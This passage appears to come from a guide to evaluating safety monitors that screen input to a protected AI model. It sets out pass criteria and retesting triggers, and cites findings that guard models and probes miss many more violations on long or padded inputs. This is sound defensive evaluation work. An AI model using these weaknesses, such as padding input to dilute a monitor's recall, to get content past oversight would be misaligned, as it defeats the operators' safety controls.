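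1. Every test at a limit gives the expected result. This part is ordinary software, so a single unexplained failure is enough to reject the system.
2. The protected model receives no text that the monitor hasn't read, except under written exceptions that the system logs.
3. Measured recall is at least 90% in every cell up to the cap. At each length, with all positions and fillers pooled, the lower end of the confidence interval is also at least 90%, after allowing for repeated violations.
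4. The false positive rate for whole documents, after combining all calls, is shown to be below 1% at each length.
5. Invalid outputs are below 0.5% at each length after any retry.
6. Recall on violations spread over a long input meets its own target.

The third criterion uses two standards because requiring statistical proof in every cell would reject good monitors. With 240 violations per cell, a monitor with a true recall of 95% would lack statistical proof of 90% recall in about one cell in five, but its measured recall would fall below 90% in only about one cell in 2,000. A cell with a true recall of 85% would still have only about a 2% chance of a measured recall of 90% or more.

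The acceptable error rates should depend on which error does more harm. Artificial Analysis suggests prioritizing recall in clinical tools and child safety, and prioritizing letting harmless content through on social platforms and in creative tools. If the monitor fails only at the longest lengths, the operator can lower the cap on content per call and retest.

### When to test again

A longer policy is a reason to retest the monitor even if the model hasn't changed, because it may make the input chunks smaller and gives the monitor more rules to apply.

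A new model always needs its own test on long inputs, even if it is a newer version from the same developer. In Chen and colleagues' test, version 3 of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard caught 78% of violations at 256 words, compared with 64% for version 2. At 16,384 words, version 3 caught 14% of violations with a false positive rate of 45%, while version 2 caught 22% with a false positive rate of 14%. An operator who compared the two only on short inputs could have upgraded to a monitor that did worse on long ones.

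Further training can improve a monitor's results on one test and worsen them on another. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on artificial logs, such as records of company spending, with a policy stating which transactions needed approval. The model became slightly better at finding malicious commands inserted into transcripts but worse at finding a disabled firewall in padded ones. Probes need retesting even after retraining on the same data, because Kramár and colleagues found that probe performance varied considerably with the random starting point.

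The same applies to changes in the tokenizer, the reasoning setting, the threshold, the chunk size or the software that prepares the text. If the protected model has a larger context window and someone raises its length cap without raising the monitor's, this can also break the rule that both models read the same text.

After a change, the operator can first rerun only the tests at each limit, the shortest length, and the longest length at the hardest position, then run the rest of the grid if any result has moved by more than chance would explain. This smaller set is small enough to run every week as a precaution when a provider hosts the monitor and may update it without notice.
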